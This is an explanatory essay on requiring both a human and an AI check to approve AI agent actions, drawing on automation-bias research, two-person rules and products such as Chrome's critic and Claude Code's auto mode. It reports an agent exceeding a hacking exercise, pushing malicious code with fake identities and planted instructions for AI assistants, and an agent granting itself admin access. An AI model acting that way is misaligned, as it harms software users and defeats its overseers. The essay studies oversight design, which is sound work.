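# Requiring both a human and an AI to approve an action: better oversight or rubber-stamping?

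## What a rule that both must agree is, and what it is not

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as opening web pages, running commands, sending messages, and spending money. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers require approval before an agent's proposed action is carried out. The approver may be a person, a second AI model, or both. Requiring both is the strictest option, but people disagree about what the person's approval adds once the AI has approved.

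Suppose a user tells the agent in Google's Chrome browser to buy a T-shirt. The agent reads the shop's pages, fills the cart and reaches the payment. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the agent proposes and judges only whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but never the raw web page, because a page can contain planted instructions that hijack the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. If the critic rejects the action, the agent has to stop or plan again. Before completing a purchase or payment, the agent also tries to pause and either get the user's permission or let the user complete the last step. When both safeguards work, the money leaves the account only if the critic lets the payment through and the user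 agrees to it.

### The rule

Under a both-must-agree rule, an action goes ahead only if the human and the AI each approve it. This is also called a conjunctive rule, after the logical "and". An automated check, such as a critic, is an AI model that reviews a proposed action before it runs and can block it. An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or refuse one action by an agent.

| Human approves? | Automated check approves? | Outcome |
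|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The action goes ahead |
| Yes | No | No action |
| No | Yes | No action |
| No | No | No action |

Each party holds a veto, so neither can push an action through alone. Real designs usually leave a way around the veto. In Chrome, the agent can return control to the user after the critic repeatedly rejects its actions, and the user can then pay manually, so the critic can block the agent but not the user. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) proposes the rule outright for risky actions, but would also let the human override the AI with more friction or a delay.

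The same logic appears in medicine. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe two rules for combining a human's judgement with an algorithm's. Under "Diagnostic Skepticism", the final decision is positive exactly when both judgements are positive. Under "Diagnostic Alertness", it is positive when at least one of them is. In screening, Diagnostic Alertness amounts to an either-may-flag (disjunctive) rule, under which the clinic takes a case further if the human or the AI flags it.

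If either the radiologist or the AI can flag a patient, the patient goes home only when both find nothing. An either-may-flag rule is therefore also a both-must-agree rule for sending patients home. Whether a procedure requires both to agree depends on which outcome counts as the action.

### Advice, plain approval and escalation

When an AI only advises, the human makes the decision. Clinical decision support, the software that warns doctors about drug interactions or marks suspicious areas on a scan, normally works this way. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Each case contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. If a prescription triggered an alert, the student could drop the medicine or give a reason and prescribe it anyway. Students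 overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of the cases that had them. A rule that both must agree would have blocked those prescriptions.

Advice from the AI and the both-must-agree rule produce different outcomes only when the human approves an action and the AI rejects it. When the AI approves or raises no alarm, the human's answer decides the outcome under both.

Plain human approval is easy to mistake for a rule that both must agree. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can run in a manual mode in which it shows the user a command and waits for permission. Only the user's decision is a check here, because the agent proposed the command and its "approval" can never block it. If planted text has hijacked the agent into proposing a payment, that proposal is the fault a second check should catch, so it can't also count as approval.

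Plain approval has been the common arrangement. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked a person to approve individual actions as of April 2026. None used what they call intent anchoring, where a model checks each action against the user's original request. That count of zero was soon out of date. Anthropic, whose Claude Code was among the systems they discussed, announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would send every action through an automated check.

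Auto mode works by escalation, with the human seeing only what the AI flags, so it is still not a rule that both must agree. Actions that the check classifies as safe run without a prompt. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software falls back to manual approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simpler related design, the "Approval Gate", in which fixed rules first block dangerous actions, then allow low-risk ones, and the rest go to a person.

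Escalation is nearly the opposite of requiring both to agree. If the check approves, the action runs without the human being asked. If the check objects, the human may still be able to allow it. So an action goes ahead when *either* approves, except in a few categories that the check never approves (such as sending code or secrets to an outside party in auto mode). A harmful action that the check misses never reaches a person, so escalation can't stop any action that the check wouldn't stop alone.

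Today's agents mostly use plain approval or escalation, and Chrome requires both approvals only at a short list of sensitive steps. Most careful studies of people working with AI come from clinics, where the AI advises. In all seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyse, clinicians gave a diagnosis unaided, saw the AI's answer, and then made the final decision, which the AI could not veto.

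This limits how far the clinical evidence applies to the rule. When a clinician overlooks something because the AI overlooked it too, the same failure would occur under the rule, since both would approve the action. When a clinician gives in to a false alarm, it hardly matters for the rule, because the AI's objection would have blocked the action anyway. The clinicians also knew that the decision was theirs. A person who knows that an AI must also approve might check less carefully, and no study of advice can measure that. Finally, every invented patient in the prescribing experiment had a real error to find, while most of what an agent asks permission for is harmless.

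Clinical studies partly make up for this by using a human-first order, in which the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's. This provides two separate verdicts on every case along with the correct answer, so anyone can work out what a both-must-agree rule would have done. In AI-first order, the person sees the AI's verdict before judging, so it may influence their own. An approval prompt that appears only after an automated check has passed the action is effectively AI-first even if it displays no verdict, because a user who knows about the check can infer that the action passed.

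### Measuring the checkers

The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that a checker stops. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company was making the case for its own product. The testers were also not working on code they cared about, so developers guarding their own projects might catch more, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

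A harmful action can come from an attacker or from overreach, which is when an agent goes beyond the task it was given. In one internal incident that Anthropic reports, an agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control.

The opposite mistake is a false stop, a good action that a checker blocks, as when a critic rejects a legitimate payment because the shop's payment processor trades under an unfamiliar name. Some invented figures show what the both-must-agree rule does to the two kinds of mistake. An agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent. The automated check stops 18 of the frauds and 49 of the good payments. A person reviewing the same payments stops 12 frauds and 10 good payments. Suppose the rule combines them and each gives the verdict they would have given alone:

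- The pair stops at least 18 frauds, and all 20 if the person happens to catch the two that the check missed.
- The pair blocks between 49 and 59 good payments, depending on how far the two sets of false stops overlap.

So the pair never catches less than its better member, and it never makes fewer false stops than whichever member makes more of them.

Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, is a harder standard. It means that a human and an AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. With *X* for the truth, Campagner and colleagues write it as two conditions that must both hold:

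Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*) and Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*)

In one of their seven studies, endoscopists classifying colorectal lesions were right 77% of the time alone and the AI 73%. Together they were right 80% of the time, which is complementarity because they did better than either alone. Radiologists reading knee scans improved from 76% to 77% with the help of an AI, but the AI scored 80% by itself, so they would have been more accurate if they had adopted its answers.

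The pair also fails the test in the invented payments example. The person alone makes 18 mistakes (8 missed frauds and 10 false stops), while the pair makes between 49 and 61. The pair catches more fraud but is less accurate overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed fraud is compared with a delayed purchase, and accuracy weights the two equally. A both-must-agree rule can therefore be worth having without complementarity, and a team can show complementarity while letting through more harmful actions than its AI would alone.

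### How the human's check can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it leads people both to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. Researchers call the first an error of omission and the second an error of commission. For example, a user makes an error of omission by never opening an invoice because no warning appeared, and an error of commission by approving a payment that the check marked as safe, despite having noticed that the payee's name is wrong.

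Lyell and colleagues found that students without decision support missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases. When the software was running but gave no alert about that medicine, they missed it in 78%. The missing alert may not account for the whole rise, because in those same cases the software also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine, which may have drawn attention away. Students left out the safe medicine in 64% of cases with the false alarm. Without decision support, they left out a safe medicine in 7% of cases. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system.

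Rubber-stamping means approving something without an examination that could have led to refusal. The evidence usually cited is that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, nearly all of which a careful reviewer would also approve. The 13.6% is stronger evidence than the 97% because a planted dangerous command can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, which a high approval rate cannot do.

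People can also rubber-stamp actions when no second AI is reviewing them. The testers in that experiment reviewed commands manually, with no automated verdict to rely on, and most of them still let the command through. When both must agree, automation bias can add to habit, because a person who is used to clicking yes now also has a reason to think that something else has already checked.

### What the rule leaves alone

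A rule that both must agree guards only against wrongful action, not wrongful inaction. It lets either party block an action, but one party's yes cannot rescue an action that the other has wrongly refused, and the rule cannot prompt an action that nobody proposed. Of the 1,049 prescribing errors that Lyell and colleagues recorded, 440 were necessary medicines that the students failed to prescribe, and an additional veto could not have corrected any of them. When little is at stake, a wrongful veto is a nuisance, but where failing to act does harm, it hurts people.

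Whether the rule gives better oversight or rubber-stamping is really two questions, whether the pair stops more errors than either would alone and whether the human's contribution lasts in daily use. If each gives an independent verdict, the pair stops at least as many errors as either would alone, and how many more it stops than the AI depends on how often the human catches what the AI lets through. Correlated misses, where both overlook the same errors more often than chance would produce, reduce that gain. If the human comes to approve whatever passes the automated check, the rule only adds a delay to that check, though the log still records two approvals for every action. An afternoon's experiment with attentive volunteers can answer the first question but not the second.

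## The case for two different checkers

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for requiring both human and AI approval. He adapts the idea from two-factor login, where a thief who has stolen a password still needs the owner's phone. For an AI agent's actions, Buterin writes, the two factors should be the human and the language model.

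Buterin favours requiring both because humans and language models each have weaknesses the other may lack. People are absent-minded, fall for tricks and don't study large databases of past scams. Language models make mistakes too, and an attacker can optimise an input against a particular model. Buterin also worries about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a developer trains into a model to appear in response to a certain trigger. That trigger would not affect a person reading the same message. He hopes that humans and models "fail in distinct ways", so that requiring both is much safer than relying on either.

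The messaging tool Buterin built puts half of this into practice. It sits between his AI agent and his email and Signal accounts. The agent can read messages and write to Buterin himself without asking. Before it writes to anyone else, he has to confirm the message in a separate window. He is mainly worried about incoming messages with planted instructions that make the agent send scams to his contacts or leak his private data.

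The tool enforces only the human's confirmation. When Buterin tested it with a scam email, the model refused the first time, but the second time it only advised him to "reconsider before sending this email", which left the decision to him. Under the rule he recommends, the model's objection would have blocked the email unless he went through a slower override.

Buterin advises developers who connect agents to cryptocurrency wallets to require human confirmation as well, but thinks it reasonable to let up to $100 a day go through without it. That cap limits how much money a hijacked agent can lose, but not how much information it can leak, because a payment on a public blockchain can carry data that anyone can read. So he would also restrict the number of unattended payments and the data attached to them. Exempting small payments may also leave few enough prompts for a person to read.

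### What independence would buy

Suppose the human catches 70% of bad actions and the AI catches 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the human's chance of catching a bad action is 70% whether or not the AI has caught it. Out of 100 bad actions, the AI lets 10 through and the human stops 7 of those, so the pair catches 97%:

1 − (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.97

False stops accumulate in the same way. If the human wrongly stops 5% of good actions and the AI wrongly stops 10%, the pair stops 14.5%:

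1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.145

Good actions usually far outnumber bad ones, so the two percentages apply to very different totals. Here is what they mean for 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad:

| Who must approve | Bad actions that go ahead | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 30 | 495 |
| AI only | 10 | 990 |
| Both | 3 | about 1,436 |

Requiring the human's approval as well as the AI's prevents 7 more bad actions and stops about 446 more good ones, or roughly 64 for each bad action prevented. That may be worthwhile for large bank transfers, since a wrongly stopped transfer can usually go out the next day, while stolen money may never be recovered. It would be far too many good actions to stop just to keep an agent from opening the wrong file.

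The 70% is also generous. At the catch rates from Anthropic's coding study, 13.6% for people and 89% for auto mode, the two together would catch about 90.5% if their mistakes were independent, only 1.5 percentage points more than auto mode alone. Supporters can reply that Buterin wants the rule for risky actions, which people might check more carefully than a stream of routine commands, but the case then depends on people actually doing so.

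### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) worked out the same trade-off for organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They assume that decision-makers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and ask how an organisation's structure affects the final mistakes. They compare two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at one level and then at the next. In a polyarchy, decision-makers can approve projects separately, so a project that one rejects gets another chance.

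If each of two people approves a given project with probability *p*, and they judge independently, the chance that it goes ahead is:

- *p*² in a hierarchy
- 1 − (1 − *p*)² in a polyarchy

In a hierarchy both people must approve a project, and in a polyarchy either one can. A bad project that each person would approve 30% of the time gets through a hierarchy 9% of the time and a polyarchy 51% of the time. A good project that each would approve 90% of the time gets through a hierarchy 81% of the time and a polyarchy 99% of the time. Requiring a second approval therefore reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections, while allowing a second chance at approval does the reverse.

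A rule that a person and a machine must both approve an action is a hierarchy. Escalation, where the human can allow what the automated check has blocked, is closer to a polyarchy, in which either one's approval is enough. Which works better depends on how many proposals are bad and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, which favours the polyarchy unless the few bad actions do far more damage than the many wrongful refusals. This is a good reason to require both approvals only for risky actions, as Buterin does.

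*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), by the same two economists, extends the model beyond two approvals and treats the number of levels in a hierarchy as something to optimise. Each added checker has fewer bad actions left to catch, but nearly as many good ones to stop by mistake. In the example above, adding a third independent checker as good as the human cuts the share of bad actions that get through from 3% to 0.9%, but raises the share of good actions wrongly stopped from 14.5% to almost 19%.

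### Two keys

The practice is much older than the economics. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, defines it as an arrangement in which nobody can reach an asset alone. By 1855 an English railway company was shipping gold in safes with two locks, and it kept the keys in different towns so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves stole the gold anyway. An insider gave the ringleader a wax impression of one key, and the ringleader copied the other, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

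Banks had trouble with the same arrangement. In 1904, a committee of American bankers complained that attendants at safe-deposit vaults often handled both keys, sometimes with the customer out of sight. This meant that one person was in practice opening both locks. The committee attributed this to courtesy by the attendants or laziness by the customers.

Financial regulators still rely on the idea. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* requires banks to have the "four-eyes" principle, which includes dual control of assets and double signatures. The equivalent in computer security is dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a privileged command. *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, from myctrl.tools, suggests rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, and weighing the risk of requiring a second approval where public safety needs an immediate response.

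The strictest two-person rules apply to nuclear weapons. In American missile silos, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a launch requires two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) extends the principle to maintenance, storage and transport. Each member of a two-person team must have a reliability certificate, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. It is a violation for anyone to be alone in a restricted area with the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they don't.

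By that standard, many users who approve an agent's commands would not qualify as a second person, because they can't tell what a command does and so can't detect a wrong one. For a two-person rule to work with agents, the user would have to see something they can judge, such as the payee and the amount, rather than a page of code.

The tradition also shows why two different checkers might be better than two people. Pedersen describes the 1983 robbery of a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards held keys to the vault and each knew part of its combination. The robbers, who had help from an insider, poured a flammable liquid over both guards and got the gold. In Belfast in 2004, a gang took hostages from the households of two bank officials with vault keys, and the officials let the robbers in. In each case, one method of attack worked on both keyholders because both were human.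 An AI has no family to threaten, so a robber would need a second method that worked on the AI, which is the advantage Buterin hopes for.

### The AI as a restraint on the human

Requiring both approvals also protects against human error and dishonesty. A tired employee may approve a payment to a fraudster, and a dishonest one may propose it. An AI with a veto can block the payment in either case, at any hour and even after checking a thousand payments that week.

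The argument also applies to abuses of power. A corrupt order usually needs other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. If AI agents take over their work, that obstacle disappears unless the agents can refuse too. Anthropic addresses this concern in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its models to behave. According to Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, the company tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's own request, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful demonstrators.

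How much an AI veto restrains people depends on who controls it. A bank can impose an automated veto on its clerks, who can't switch it off. Someone who runs a model on their own laptop can replace it with a more compliant one, and a developer can train a refusal out of its own model. The veto is strongest against people who can take the action but can't change the software that reviews it. It also helps against carelessness, since a careless person has no reason to remove a check that protects them.

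### A refusal that held

In July 2026 a human reviewer stopped an AI agent from planting malicious code in public software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, went beyond the exercise and proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project. The agent then invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

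SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts that the maintainer had help from a student outside the project, who had warned that the change was malicious. The agent's accounts argued back, and under that social pressure the student began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and, with Claude's help in evaluating it, confirmed that his suspicion had been right.

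This example is about as favourable to the rule as any could be, but it did not test the rule. No automated check had to approve the change, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the agents' actions as they happened. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists similarly warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. Both points support adding a second check to the human one.

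The agent's methods also bear on Buterin's hope. It used false identities to deceive people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. These different attacks suggest that the two kinds of checker have different weak points, but a single agent tried both within a few days. Having to fool both a human and an AI makes an attacker's job harder, but perhaps not much harder if the attacker can work on both at once.

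### What the case assumes

The case for the rule rests on four assumptions:

- The human and the AI make different mistakes. To reach 97%, the human must catch 70% of the bad actions that the AI missed, and those may be the best disguised. If the human caught only 20% of them, the pair would catch 92%. How far the mistakes overlap is something to measure, not to take from the arithmetic.
- They judge separately, and the human doesn't simply approve whatever the AI has passed.
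- The human keeps paying attention. If the AI reviews the 10,000 actions first, it passes 8,920 of them to the human, and only 10 of those are bad. The human has to read about 890 proposals for each one worth refusing, and pairs of human checkers face the same problem when errors are rare.
- People will put up with the false stops. In the example the pair blocks about one good action in seven. Users who meet that many obstacles will want an easy override, and an override that is easy enough for daily use removes the AI's veto.

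## The case that human approval becomes a formality

Critics of the rule can accept that two independent checkers catch more errors than one, but they doubt that a person who approves actions alongside a good AI stays independent for long. People gradually pay less attention to what a machine handles reliably, and the machine's approval gives them a reason to approve. They also try less hard when something else is checking, and they lose skills they no longer use.

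### Attention goes elsewhere

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch for the automation's rare failures. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time.

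A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them log readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval prompt has the same weakness, since people can click it without reading what they are approving.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how a reliable aid affects attention. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to track a moving target and pressing buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events but stayed silent for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

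The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right. They estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it even though they underestimated it, which suggests that telling users an automated check is imperfect won't keep them alert.

Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. That makes the aid useful as an adviser, but less so when the human and the AI must both approve an action. The human's refusal then matters only for actions the AI has approved, and the students' vigilance fell sharply when the aid raised no alarm.

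*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. This is normally the case for people using AI agents, since they delegate tasks so they can do something else. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors.

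### When approving is the sensible choice

Even a person who pays full attention may have good reason to defer to the AI. When both must approve, a human's refusal changes the outcome only if the AI has approved. So the human should decide as if the AI has approved, and that approval is evidence that the action is fine.

Take the checkers from the earlier example, where 1 action in 100 is bad, and suppose the human reads a payment and finds it suspicious. If the two make independent mistakes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the payment is bad:

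- Before anyone checks, the odds that it is bad are 1 to 99.
- The human finds 70% of bad payments suspicious and 5% of good ones, so the suspicion multiplies the odds by 14. They become 14 to 99, a probability of about 12%.
- The AI approves 10% of bad payments and 90% of good ones, so its approval divides the odds by 9. They become 14 to 891, a probability of about 1.5%.

A human deciding alone should refuse the suspicious payment if letting a bad payment through is more than about 7 times as harmful as stopping a good one. When the AI has also approved the payment, the threshold rises to about 64. If the true ratio is 30, a careful person who would rightly have refused the payment alone should approve it under the rule requiring both approvals. The second approval isn't worth having for such payments, and treating it as a formality is correct rather than lazy.

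Hiding the AI's verdict doesn't remove this reason to defer, because a person who answers first still knows that a refusal will matter only if the AI approves. The person can still count on the AI, even though answering first may keep its verdict from influencing how they read the evidence.

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied the same logic in juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only when all the others vote guilty. Suppose each of twelve jurors independently reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely. If the other eleven vote according to their own reading and all vote guilty, the odds of guilt are 4¹¹ to 1. If the twelfth juror reads the evidence as pointing to innocence, that divides the odds by 4, to about a million to one, so the juror should still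 vote to convict.

If every doubtful juror reasons this way, eleven guilty votes no longer mean that eleven people found the evidence convincing. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, requiring unanimity can produce a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* responds with a model in which jurors can communicate and a split jury can end in a mistrial. An approval system could borrow both features by showing the user what the AI checked and sending disputed actions for another review.

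An automated check with a fixed threshold applies the same standard whatever the human is expected to do, so its approval keeps its meaning, unlike a strategic juror's vote. It is then sound for the human to defer to the AI as long as it stops 90% of bad actions of that kind. That condition fails when an attacker has tuned an action to get past the AI. If the AI passes such attacks as often as it passes good actions, its approval is no evidence that an action is good, and the suspicious payment still has a 12% chance of being bad. But the human sees the same approval either way and has no obvious cue to stop deferring.

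### Two checkers, each trying less

Careful reading also catches a bad action less often after a good automated check. In the same example, a human who spends a minute reading each action the AI has passed needs about 21 hours for each bad action stopped, compared with less than two and a half hours without the AI. Reviewers can learn from experience that their reading rarely matters.

People may also feel less responsible. Among Skitka's students, those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map missed more of the unannounced events, with a correlation of 0.44. They were asked about this afterwards, so some may have been rationalizing their lapses. The wider tendency to make less effort in a group than alone is called social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made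 more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events (31%), and the pairs did not do significantly better than the students working alone. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time. The second student in each pair also had a sheet of multiplication problems, which probably distracted them from the gauges, though it is realistic for an approver to have other work. None of these experiments gave the machine a veto, so they only indirectly measure the loss of effort under the rule.

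### Skills fade

Bainbridge argued that watching a machine also makes people worse at the job they are supposed to judge. Manual skill deteriorates without practice, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. An experienced operator who spends years monitoring may lose that expertise, and then has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

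*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study published in 2025 that gives some evidence of this among doctors. The 19 endoscopists in the study had begun to use AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that these doctors performed without the AI, some before its introduction and some after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the AI was introduced.

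A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, so Sánchez treats the study as grounds for a hypothesis, not as proof that the AI caused the decline. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six endoscopists and found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. Perhaps AI can teach beginners where to look but also let experts look less carefully, though neither study is strong enough to establish this.

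People lose practice mainly because AI agents do the work, not because a second AI checks it. A programmer who has stopped writing code would not regain practice if the developer removed the second AI. Fading skill is therefore a reason to expect less from human approval wherever agents do the work, even when a human is the only approver.

### Approval as cover

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that a human check that catches little does harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use. Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green concludes that the policies let agencies adopt tools they should have rejected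 and then blame the people who operated them.

Green gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief also blamed the investigators and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Austria, the public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected.

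Some of Green's evidence is about people who overrule an algorithm rather than approve too readily. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. If release is the action, these judges were vetoing what the AI had approved, which is the one power the both-must-agree rule gives the human. As Green reads the evidence, they used it often and mostly for the worse, so a veto that people do use isn't necessarily a good check either.

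Green wants to keep humans involved in decisions that use algorithms. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. For AI agents, this would mean testing whether approvers catch bad actions before counting their approval as a safeguard.

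In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the criticism to agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that current agents require users to do a task, supervise it and approve its steps all at once, while producing more material than anyone can follow. Users then tire, they say, and lose their grasp of what is happening and the skills to judge it.

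They also describe how hollow approvals could make agents harder to oversee. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals from users. A tired user might approve a confident, easily skimmed plan that an alert user would have questioned. If the developer counts this as a success, training favours similar plans, and the next user finds problems even harder to spot.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk, not something they have observed. Their evidence that the work wears people down comes largely from older forms of automation, studies of chatbots and essay writing, and developers' own accounts. It doesn't include a long-term study of people approving an agent's actions, and they call for more research in real deployments.

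They want developers and employers to keep human overseers but support them better. Their suggestions include having overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to test attention, rotating staff, and having overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also recommend automating checks that need no human judgement. All of this is compatible with requiring both approvals, though it would make the human's approval slower and more expensive.

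### The supporters' reply

Supporters can answer that these mechanisms apply to badly designed approval. A person who sees ten serious requests a week, with the payee and amount in plain view, is in a different position from a student watching gauges. Some evidence suggests that preparation helps. Students whom Skitka explicitly taught about the errors people make with automated aids followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.

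But the same training did not help with events that the aid failed to announce, and a harmful action that an automated check has silently passed seems more like those events. It is also hard to make people feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that, in airline-style cockpits, pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer automation errors. But the researchers' own attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

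The supporters' better reply is that a weak second check can't let through anything the first has blocked, and any bad action it stops is a gain. On this view, a careless approver wastes time but doesn't reduce safety.

That holds only if the first checker works as hard as it would alone. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how a checker might do less. In breast screening, a radiologist who sees a moderately suspicious feature might recall the patient to be on the safe side. With software that marks suspicious areas, the same radiologist might wait to see whether the software marks the feature. If it marks nothing, the radiologist doesn't recall the patient, but would have done so when working alone.

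Alberdi and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for their finding that the software reduced some readers' errors on some cases but increased other readers' errors on others. They add that complacency could not explain these effects, which could occur even in readers who said they mistrusted the software.

When the AI checks first, developers under pressure to reduce false stops may loosen its check because a person will review the action anyway. Suppose the AI's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%. The human must then stop half of the bad actions the AI misses to bring the combined rate back to 90%. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's coding study, the pair would stop about 83%, which is worse than the stricter AI alone. The supporters' arithmetic is safe only if whoever sets the AI's threshold does so as if no human review will follow.

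## The case for giving people and AI separate jobs

Supporters and critics of requiring both approvals disagree about what a person adds when an AI reviews the same action. A third view is that people and AI should mostly review different actions. The AI would decide the many routine cases, which people soon stop reading, and a person would decide the few that depend on something only a person knows or has the authority to settle. Most actions would then need only one approval, so the reviewer couldn't assume that someone else had checked.

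Anthropic and OpenAI have built versions of this into their programming agents, and two prominent medical researchers want radiologists to work similarly.

### Auto mode, step by step

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, gives a fixed order for handling each action in auto mode. With a few exceptions, the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules come first. A user can allow certain commands, forbid them, or ask for a prompt each time. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow almost anything, such as permission to run any Python program.
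2. Reading files and editing the project's own files go ahead unchecked, unless a file is specially protected.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the automated check, including most terminal commands and web requests.
4. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route.

The check is a second Claude model. By default, it blocks actions such as running freshly downloaded code, releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and overwriting a project's shared history (a "force push"). It treats the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it as trusted, and everything else as external until the user lists it as trusted.

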